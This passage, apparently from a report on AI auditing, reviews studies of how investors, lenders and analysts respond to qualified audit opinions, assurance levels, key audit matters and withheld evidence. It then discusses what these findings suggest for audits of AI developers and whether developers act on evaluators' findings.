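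Wu and colleagues, in *When auditors say “no”, does the market listen?*, looked at a wider range of opinions. They took 20,434 annual reports by 2,383 Chinese companies from 1995 to 2011 and sorted the modified opinions into those about survival and all the others. They then measured returns from ten trading days before each annual report to two days after it:

| Opinion | Return relative to the market |
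|---|---|
| Clean | +0.25% |
| Modified for reasons other than survival | −1.98% |
| Going concern | −3.21% |

This suggests that investors care about more than bankruptcy. But the annual report contains the company's results as well as the opinion, and companies with modified opinions had much worse results. The table therefore can't show how much of each fall the auditor's opinion caused.

Even an adverse opinion doesn't always hurt a company. *The curious reaction to an auditor's adverse opinion* (Zeff and Baskerville, 2018) describes a company that bought four helicopters for its wild deer operations in 1976, a week before its financial year ended, and didn't apply the depreciation standard properly. The adverse opinion had no long-term effect on the share price or on how shareholders saw the company. This is a single case, and investors may have thought that helicopter depreciation didn't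 matter.

*Market reaction to modified audit opinions* (El Badlaoui, Cherqaoui and Er-Rami, 2023) reviewed 44 studies from 2010 to 2020. Of the 22 studies in developed countries, 21 found a significant market reaction. Only six of the 22 in developing countries did, and five of those six were about China.

These totals are less decisive than they look. They count a 1% fall in prices the same as a 10% fall, and 13 of the 22 studies of developed countries were about the US. Some of the studies that found no reaction had little chance of finding one, such as a Brazilian study that had only six opinions. Outside China, only three of the 15 studies of developing countries controlled for other factors that might have moved the price. The review also says that the Chinese study by Wu and colleagues found a strong negative reaction over 12 months, but Wu and colleagues report finding none over that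 period.

### When investors already know

A share price reacts only to information that investors did not expect. If a company's shares would be worth £100 with a clean opinion and £90 with a qualified one, and investors think a qualified opinion is 80% likely, the shares will trade at about £92. When the qualified opinion arrives, they fall by only £2, although the opinion makes a difference of £10. If investors had thought it only 5% likely, the shares would have fallen by £9.50.

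This could explain why *Audit Qualifications and Share Prices* (Shevlin and Whittred, 1984) found no substantive evidence that prices moved in the month companies announced qualified opinions. Companies that received certain types of qualification had already done unusually badly over the previous 12 months. Ruiz Barbadillo (2019) notes that earlier studies found going-concern opinions informative when investors didn't seem to expect them.

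Investors may guess an auditor's opinion before it is published. In the Chinese study, prices began to fall seven or eight trading days before the annual report came out. Wu and colleagues suggest that investors had noticed the company was late in publishing, which often happens when the auditor has a problem.

It can also be hard to tell when investors learned of a qualified opinion. Wu and colleagues report that in 1984 Dodd and others found no systematic reaction in US data, perhaps because they couldn't tell which day the opinions became public. Letourneau's *Evidence on whether media disclosure of "subject to" audit opinions affects stock prices* describes a 1986 study in which Dopuch, Holthausen and Leftwich found that prices fell when the Wall Street Journal reported a "subject to" opinion. This was odd because the newspaper was repeating information that was already public. Letourneau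 looked for the same effect in more recent data and didn't find it.

Withdrawing a qualification seems to move share prices too. Fields and Wilkins (1991), in *The information content of withdrawn audit qualifications*, studied 52 cases between 1978 and 1987 in which an auditor withdrew a "subject to" opinion and no other news came out that might have affected the price. Returns rose around the announcement. But investors may also have learned from the withdrawal that the underlying lawsuit or other problem was over, and may have been reacting to that.

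### Troubled companies get worse opinions

Companies in financial trouble are more likely to receive modified opinions, and their share prices would often fall anyway. Wu and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the opinion from that of the financial trouble by scoring each company on eight measures of financial performance, such as profit, cash flow and debt. Once they took the score into account, the fall in share price was still statistically significant for companies with going-concern opinions, but not for those with other modified opinions.

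The opinions were still informative. Wu and colleagues matched companies that had equally bad results in the same year and found that those with modified opinions recovered much more slowly. Investors seemed to understand this, since poor results lowered the share price more when the company also had a modified opinion. The opinion may therefore have had its effect by changing how investors read the company's own figures. In the version published in 2020, Wu and colleagues also report that companies with modified opinions were more likely to misreport their results or lose their stock exchange listing.

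A company's own disclosures can lower its share price, just as poor results can. *Investor reaction to auditors' going concern emphasis of matter* uses a change in Canadian rules that required auditors to add a paragraph whenever a company disclosed doubts about its survival. Before the change, prices fell when the company described those doubts in severe terms, but not when it used weak ones. A study that looked only at companies with an auditor's paragraph could easily mistake a reaction to the company's words for a reaction to the auditor's.

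Small differences in method can reverse a result. According to Wu and colleagues, a 2015 version of *Measuring the market response to going concern modifications* (Myers, Shipman and colleagues, 2018) found no detectable market reaction after controlling for other news released at the same time. El Badlaoui and colleagues count the 2018 version among the studies that did find a reaction.

Researchers also disagree about whether investors react fully at the time. Taffler, Kausar and Tan, in *The Going-Concern Market Anomaly*, found that prices drifted down by another 14% in the year after a company's first going-concern opinion, which suggests that investors had underreacted. Wu and colleagues found no such drift in China, where small investors dominate and might have been expected to overlook the warning. They point out that results have depended on how researchers estimate normal returns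 and how they treat companies that leave the stock exchange.

### Reactions to missing evidence

These studies rarely isolate the situation in which an auditor wanted evidence and couldn't get it:

| Study | Kind of report | What was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Abdel-khalik and colleagues | "Subject to" opinion | Tax claim or lawsuit |
| Bamber and Stratton | Explanatory paragraph | Uncertainty that the company had disclosed |
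| LaSalle and Anandarajan | Disclaimer | Lawsuit or doubts about survival |
| Menon and Williams | Going-concern report | Doubts about survival |
| Wu and colleagues | All modified opinions | Doubts about survival, with every other reason in a second group |
| Zeff and Baskerville | Adverse opinion | An error in the accounts |

Wu and colleagues labelled the second group in the Chinese study as violations of accounting or disclosure rules, but it contains every modified opinion that didn't mention financial or operating trouble. A company that locked its auditor out of a warehouse would be in the same group as one that had overstated its profits. The group also includes clean opinions with explanatory notes, which Chinese auditors often gave in place of a qualified opinion. The average return of −1.98% therefore doesn't show how investors respond when a company locks its auditor out.

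In Italy, *Going concern modifications and related disclosures* found that doubts about a company's survival moved share prices mostly when they appeared in an unqualified opinion. By contrast, it reports that Ianniello and Galloppo found that from 2007 to 2010 prices fell only when the doubts came with a qualified opinion, and rose when they came with an unqualified one. But an auditor can qualify an opinion because of an error or because of missing evidence, and their result doesn't separate the two. The timing also matters, because from 2009 Italian regulators required companies to tell the market immediately when an unqualified opinion contained such doubts.

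US share prices are unlikely to show how readers respond to a scope qualification, because listed companies almost never publish one. Any company that did would also be in trouble with the securities regulator, and investors might be reacting to that instead.

*Bank loan officers' perceptions of the new audit report* (Miller and colleagues, 1993) studied how loan officers saw a new standard report and new formats for two kinds of qualified opinion. Officers at larger banks appeared to view scope limitations, which are gaps in the evidence available to the auditor, less favourably than officers at smaller banks did. This comparison doesn't show how much a scope limitation would hurt a borrower, or whether either group thought it was worse than an error. But it suggests that the same gap in the evidence can have different consequences depending on who reads about it.

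Readers might react more strongly to missing evidence than to a known error, because an error of £10,000 has a known size, whereas missing evidence could conceal a problem of almost any size. They might also react less strongly, because the error is certain and the missing evidence might have shown no problem. In principle, readers should also care whether the company refused to provide the evidence or was unable to. None of the studies in the table tested whether they do.

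### Which findings carry over to AI

Of the people who read audit reports on AI developers, insurers are probably the most like loan officers. Both price risk, deal with one client at a time, and can ask for more information before deciding. An insurer who reads that a developer withheld its test logs can demand to see them, or charge more if the developer refuses. The effects found in lending may therefore run in the same direction for insurers.

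The size of the effects won't carry over to AI audits. A bank can estimate how often companies with a certain cash flow fail to repay their loans, then judge how much an auditor's doubts should add to that estimate. An insurer has no comparable record of disasters caused by advanced AI. The Canadian officers could also give the audit opinion only 9 points out of 100 because they learned so much else from the accounts. A reader of an AI audit usually has fewer facts that she can check for herself, so she could give the opinion more weight, or she might ignore it if she can't work out what a missing log means for the risk.

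Business customers are harder to predict. A hospital buying access to a model may have nobody who can read a safety report closely, and unlike a lender, it can't adjust an interest rate to reflect a small doubt. It either buys the model or doesn't, so a disclaimer could stop a few customers from buying and have no effect on the rest. The finding about second opinions might still apply. If a developer admits that it skipped a test, customers may take the admission more seriously when an auditor repeats it, provided they believe the auditor is independent of the developer that pays her.

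Regulators often respond to a qualified opinion or disclaimer by following a rule, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does when it rejects a set of accounts. Knowing how a loan officer feels about a disclaimer therefore does little to help predict what a regulator will do. Government bodies can also choose not to act, as Congress did when it kept funding the Pentagon through years of disclaimers on its financial statements.

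The public is even less like the people in these studies. Members of the public cannot refuse a developer a loan, so a disclaimer that alarmed them might not affect the developer unless they persuaded a politician, a journalist or a customer to act.

Share prices are a poor guide to how readers respond to a disclaimer, because a company's share price depends on much more than one safety claim. Suppose a disclaimer about test logs cut the value of a large technology company's AI business by 5%, and that business made up a tenth of the company's value. The share price would fall by 0.5%, which would be hard to tell from an ordinary day's trading. Share prices also reflect only what shareholders expect to gain or lose. If most of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on other people, the price might barely move even if the disclaimer were an important warning.

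The effect of surprise should carry over better to AI audits, because it doesn't depend on anything specific to accounting. If a developer announces in advance that its auditor won't see certain logs, the disclaimer will have less effect, just as a qualified opinion does when investors expect it. This isn't necessarily bad, since readers learn of the gap either way, but the developer could describe the gap as routine months before the auditor can explain why it is serious. If a developer gets the same disclaimer every year, readers may stop reacting to it without ever deciding that the missing evidence is unimportant.

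The Chinese finding that audit opinions change how investors read other figures is also relevant. Someone who reads that a model scored low on a test of hacking skills should trust the score less if the auditor couldn't confirm which version the developer tested. Investors seem to use opinions this way when they read a company's profits, but they have had decades of practice and can see the next year whether they were right. Readers of AI audits have had very little practice and may never find out whether a reassuring score was accurate.

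Inexperienced readers may also misunderstand qualified opinions and disclaimers. According to Wu and colleagues, Chen, Su and Zhao found that share prices fell after modified opinions in the early years of the Shanghai stock exchange, but warned that investors unfamiliar with such opinions might have taken them as signs of bankruptcy. Similarly, people who see their first disclaimer on an AI model might think the auditor had found the model dangerous.

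Researchers could test this directly by giving insurance underwriters the same description of a model and varying only the auditor's report. Some would read a clean opinion, some a qualified one, some a disclaimer after a refusal, and some a disclaimer after a fire. The researchers would need about 140 underwriters for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one in the Canadian tax case, assuming answers varied as much. In total, that is far more people than most of these experiments had.

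## How readers respond to assurance levels, highlighted matters and missing information

Anyone who reads a disclaimer knows that the auditor had a problem. A limited-assurance report is easier to misread, because it sounds favourable. Readers who don't know what accountants mean by "nothing came to our attention" may not realise how little work the auditor did.

### Telling limited from reasonable assurance

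In 1997 an international committee of auditors proposed a sliding scale of assurance from absolute to low. Readers would work out the level partly from the auditor's description of her work. Roebuck, Simnett and Ho (2000), in *Understanding assurance services reports*, tested this idea by giving shareholders reports that described more or less work and covered either past events or forecasts. The shareholders attached more assurance to reports about the past, but the researchers found no difference based on the amount of work described. An AI auditor therefore can't assume that readers will judge the depth of her audit from a list of what she did.

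A larger study was more encouraging. Hasan, Roebuck and Simnett (2003), in *An investigation of alternative report formats for communicating moderate levels of assurance*, tested four formats that auditors were using for lighter audits of environmental and sustainability reports:

- An opinion on the procedures
- Negative assurance ("nothing came to our attention")
- Positive assurance
- Positive assurance with a paragraph on the limitations

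The 792 shareholders generally thought the four report formats gave less assurance than a traditional full audit report. The only significant difference among the four was that shareholders rated the opinion on procedures above positive assurance with a limitations paragraph. The limitations paragraph may have made readers more cautious, but the two formats also differ in the kind of opinion, so the comparison can't isolate the paragraph's effect.

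Wording may explain why some readers notice the assurance level and others don't. Low and Boo (2012), in *Do Contrasting Statements Improve Users' Understanding of Different Assurance Levels*, studied sentences that compare the evidence and assurance in limited-assurance audits with those in reasonable-assurance audits. At the time, auditors had to include such sentences only in limited-assurance reports.

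| Reports with a comparison | Readers who could tell the levels apart |
|---|---|
| Neither | None |
| Limited assurance only | Those who knew more about assurance |
| Both | Both groups |

A direct comparison therefore seems to help readers more than a description of the work alone. An AI auditor working at the lowest AI Assurance Level, AAL-1, could write that she did much less than a higher-level audit requires and that she would probably have missed a training run the company had concealed.

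### Evidence from sustainability reports

Recent experiments have used sustainability reports, in which companies describe their environmental and social record. Audits of these reports resemble AI audits more than audits of company accounts do, because many companies can choose whether to have one and how deep it should be, and readers are less used to them.

Bhaskar, Hales and colleagues (2025), in *Managing Expectations*, showed 117 MBA students and 110 experienced auditors a fictional electronics company's report on its water use. Each person also read an audit report giving either limited or reasonable assurance, then rated from 1 to 11 how confident they were that the information was fairly stated, accurate and complete. The averages were:

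| | Reasonable assurance | Limited assurance | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditors | 7.52 | 5.80 | 1.72 |
| MBA students | 7.38 | 6.49 | 0.89 |

The students understood that limited assurance was weaker, but their confidence fell only about half as much as the auditors' did. They also had more help than most readers get, because the limited-assurance report stated that the work was "substantially less in scope" and participants could continue only after correctly answering questions about what they had read.

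The evidence for this gap isn't very strong. If students and auditors responded alike, a difference at least this large in either direction would occur by chance about 8% of the time. (Bhaskar and colleagues report 4% because they had predicted the direction.) Auditors also know more about the work, but they could be too pessimistic about limited assurance, so their ratings aren't necessarily correct.

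Another experiment found that readers can get the levels backwards. Dilla, Janvrin and colleagues (2023), in *The influence of sustainability assurance report format and level*, tested 436 nonprofessional American investors. When the audit reports on sustainability and on the accounts were separate, participants found the sustainability information more credible, and were more willing to invest, if the assurance was limited. When the reports were combined, the level made no difference. In an earlier conference paper by the same researchers, Janvrin, Dilla and colleagues (2017), *The Influence of Sustainability Assurance Report Level and Format on Investor Judgments*, participants said that limited assurance seemed stronger.

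Dilla and colleagues suggest that slight changes in wording can cause this mistake. Perhaps "nothing came to our attention" sounds as if the auditor looked everywhere and found no problems, while "in our opinion" sounds like a personal view. An auditor of AI developers could test her wording on a few readers before relying on it.

Professional readers seem to do better. Quick and Yalçin (2025), in *The Impact of Combating Bribery and Corruption Report Assurance*, gave Turkish financial analysts a fictional construction company's report on how it fights bribery. The final sample had 116 analysts, who answered on a scale from 1 to 7:

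| | No assurance | Limited | Reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much assurance they thought the auditor gave | Not asked | 4.3 | 5.1 |
| How much they trusted the bribery report | 3.5 | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| How likely they were to recommend the shares | 2.8 | 4.7 | 4.9 |

The analysts could tell the levels apart, but limited assurance alone produced about two-thirds of the increase in trust and 90% of the increase in recommendations. These shares are rough, because only 23 or 24 analysts read each version. If AI developers' insurers and customers responded the same way, a developer would get most of the commercial benefit from a light audit and have little reason to pay for a thorough one.

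Quick and Yalçin started with 237 analysts and excluded 121 who failed simple attention checks, including 84 who couldn't correctly answer whether anyone had given assurance on the bribery report. Of the 52 people who saw the version without assurance, 29 failed the checks. They had read that a large firm approved the company's accounts every year, and many presumably assumed that this covered the bribery report too. Similarly, someone who hears that an AI developer passed a data security audit might think the auditor also checked its safety tests.

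Quick and Yalçin's review of earlier research found that most experiments support a stronger effect for reasonable assurance. But results from people who pass attention checks probably overstate how well ordinary readers would do.

### Drawing attention to particular matters

According to *The informational content of key audit matters* (Küster, 2025), critics complained during the 2008 financial crisis that pass-or-fail audit reports did little to help readers predict risks. Regulators responded by adding sections on key audit matters, which the US calls critical audit matters. The US version covers matters that required "especially challenging, subjective, or complex auditor judgment" and how the auditor dealt with them (Federal Register, 2017).

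Matters highlighted by an auditor can change what investors do. Christensen, Glover and Wolfe (2014), in *Do critical audit matter paragraphs in the audit report*, tested business school graduates who invest in individual shares. Some read a paragraph in which the auditor highlighted the difficulty of checking the company's fair value estimates (such as what some of its assets would sell for). Others read the standard audit report, or found the same information in the managers' footnotes. Those who read the auditor's paragraph were more likely to change their investment decision than either of the other groups. This fits Bamber and Stratton's finding that lenders treat an auditor's paragraph as an independent second opinion.

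The effect was weaker when the auditor added a paragraph explaining how the matter was resolved. Readers have reason to feel reassured if the auditor resolved it herself, but they may feel just as reassured when she only repeats a developer's claim to have fixed a problem.

Other researchers found a similar warning effect. *New 'Critical Audit Matters' Serve as Warning for Investors* (University of Texas at Austin, 2016) describes a series of studies in which attorneys, financial analysts and investors read mock audit reports with and without sections on critical audit matters.

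Auditors don't explain to readers what an audit can and can't do just by warning them about one matter. In *The effect of disclosing key audit matters and accounting standard precision*, Coram and Wang (2020) found that key audit matters alone did not change the audit expectation gap, the difference between what readers expect of an audit and what auditors think it provides. An AI developer's auditor who highlights a difficult test would therefore still need to explain how deep the audit was.

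Highlighting too many matters may also distract readers from other important information. Sirois, Bédard and Bera (2018), in *The informational value of key audit matters in the auditor's report*, used eye tracking to see how people read accounts when the auditor highlighted one matter, three matters or none. Participants found information related to the highlighted matters faster and spent relatively more attention on it. But when the auditor highlighted several matters, they paid less attention to the rest of the accounts. Eye tracking doesn't measure how well people understand what they read. Still, an auditor of an AI developer who highlights three minor difficulties could draw readers away from a serious one that she mentions elsewhere.

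The matters highlighted in these experiments were all difficult judgements, whereas an AI auditor who never received a log may have nothing to judge. Readers might respond more strongly to missing evidence, but these experiments can't show whether they would.

### When silence is bad news

A developer can also avoid an unfavourable report by not commissioning an audit, or by publishing only the results it likes. Economists have argued that this shouldn't work.

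Suppose four developers took the same safety test and scored 80, 60, 40 and 20. Each can prove its score at no cost, none can lie about it, and an insurer knows that they all have one. If all four stay silent, the insurer can only assume that each scored the average, 50. The developers with 80 and 60 therefore benefit from publishing, and do so. The insurer then knows that the remaining two average 30, so the developer with 40 publishes too. Only the developer with 20 is left, and the insurer can infer its score even if it stays silent, a result economists call unravelling.

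The argument fails if some developers have nothing to publish. Suppose 100 developers have safety scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, but 25 of them lost their results in accidents unrelated to their scores, and the insurer doesn't know which 25. Developers with bad results can then withhold them and be mistaken for developers that lost theirs.

The cut-off for publishing is the score at which a developer does equally well either way, so it must equal the average score of the silent developers. If a share q of developers lost their results, and the cut-off is t, then:

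t = [q × 50 + (1 − q) × (t/100) × (t/2)] ÷ [q + (1 − q) × (t/100)]

The first term in the top line is for developers that lost their results, who average 50. The second is for those hiding a score below t, who average t/2. Solving for t gives:

t = 100 × √q ÷ (1 + √q)

With q at 25%, the cut-off is about 33. Of the 75 developers that still have results, 25 score below 33 and withhold them. These 25 average 17, while the 25 that lost their results by accident average 50, and the insurer assigns all 50 a score of 33. The developers that withhold results therefore look better than they are, at the expense of those that lost theirs.

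If only 4% of developers had lost their results, the cut-off would fall to about 17, and 16 developers instead of 25 would hide their scores. Rules that make developers keep their records therefore make silence more informative. An auditor who finds out why the evidence is missing has the same effect, because a developer with a bad score can't pass as one that lost its results if the auditor reports that it refused to show the score. In the earlier example, a refusal likewise raised the chance that a claim was false from 10% to 31%, while a fire didn't change it.

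Trade secrets also let developers hide low scores. Suppose no results are lost, but proving a score would reveal a secret worth 10 points to the developer. Developers scoring below 20 would then stay silent, and the insurer would treat each of them as having scored 10. A developer scoring exactly 20 would end up with 10 whether it stayed silent or published its score and gave up the secret. If the auditor could confirm the score without revealing the secret, developers would no longer have this reason to stay silent.

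### Whether readers notice what is missing

Unravelling also requires sceptical readers. If the insurer assumed that every silent developer was average, all those scoring below 50 would stay silent. If scores were spread evenly, the insurer would overestimate these developers by 25 points on average.

The sustainability experiments hint at how sceptical readers are. Bhaskar and colleagues' students gave the water report an average of 7.4 out of 11 for being fairly stated, but only 6.3 for being complete. They seem to have allowed for missing information, at least when a question prompted them to. The result for the Turkish analysts is less reassuring, because any who failed to notice that the bribery report had no assurance couldn't have drawn a conclusion from the lack of it.

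Readers may also draw conclusions from a company's choice of a lighter audit. The students in Bhaskar and colleagues' study considered managers slightly more credible if they had chosen reasonable assurance (6.7 against 6.2), although this difference could be due to chance. The auditors did not, perhaps because they knew how common limited assurance is. Fewer than one in ten large US companies that publish sustainability reports choose reasonable assurance, and readers can learn little about a company from a choice that nearly all companies make. They would have more reason to be suspicious of an AI developer that chose a light audit while its competitors paid for thorough ones.

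One solution is to require auditors to say so when they have nothing to report. Under PCAOB's *AS 3101*, a US auditor must describe any critical audit matters or, where the requirement applies, state that there were none. Readers then don't have to guess whether the auditor found none or forgot to mention them. AI auditors could include a similar standard line that lists any evidence they requested but did not get, or states that they got everything. That would have helped readers of the four outside evaluations in Staufer and colleagues' sample that gave no information about access or resources. METR's redaction statement already does something similar for information that METR saw but could not publish.

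### How AI companies respond to evaluators' findings

None of the people in these experiments read an audit of an AI developer, so the results don't directly show how readers would respond to a qualified opinion or disclaimer on one. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026 by the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, did study AI evaluations, but it looked mainly at whether the developers acted on them.

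The study collected 1,120 findings about frontier models from 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, published between March 2023 and August 2026. It classed 211 as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard under developers' own safety frameworks. Of these, 179 met its criteria for significant risk.

The study found no specific and proportionate public response from the company for 154 of the 179 findings (86%). To count, a response had to be a specific measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access, that the company publicly documented and explicitly linked to the finding. The study also documented some use in government policy for 40 of the 211 findings, but only one case involved binding action.

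The 86% (154 of 179 findings) would include any that a developer fixed quietly or addressed by announcing a new safeguard without crediting the evaluator, so it is not the share that companies ignored. If companies had privately fixed half of the 154, they would have acted on 102 of the 179 findings, or 57%.

By the logic of unravelling, readers should treat a developer's silence about a finding as at least mildly bad news, because a developer that had fixed a serious flaw would usually say so. But some developers have honest reasons to stay quiet, and readers can't tell them from those that did nothing. Describing a fix can help attackers get around it, and admitting that an evaluator was right could be awkward in a lawsuit.

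The figures also can't show whether a different kind of report would have had more effect. A company might respond faster to a disclaimer that its insurer reads than to a finding in an academic paper, or it might ignore both.

The study compares AI evaluation with oversight of food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommends formal mechanisms for access, response, remediation, verification and follow-up. For example, a law could give developers 60 days to reply publicly to each serious finding. A developer that didn't reply in time would be breaking the law, and readers wouldn't have to interpret its silence.

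A developer could still reply by refusing to act, as X did when it rejected FTI's recommendations on its risk assessments, but X gave reasons that readers could judge. A developer could also claim to have fixed a problem when it hadn't, so a duty to reply would work best if someone outside the company checked the fixes.
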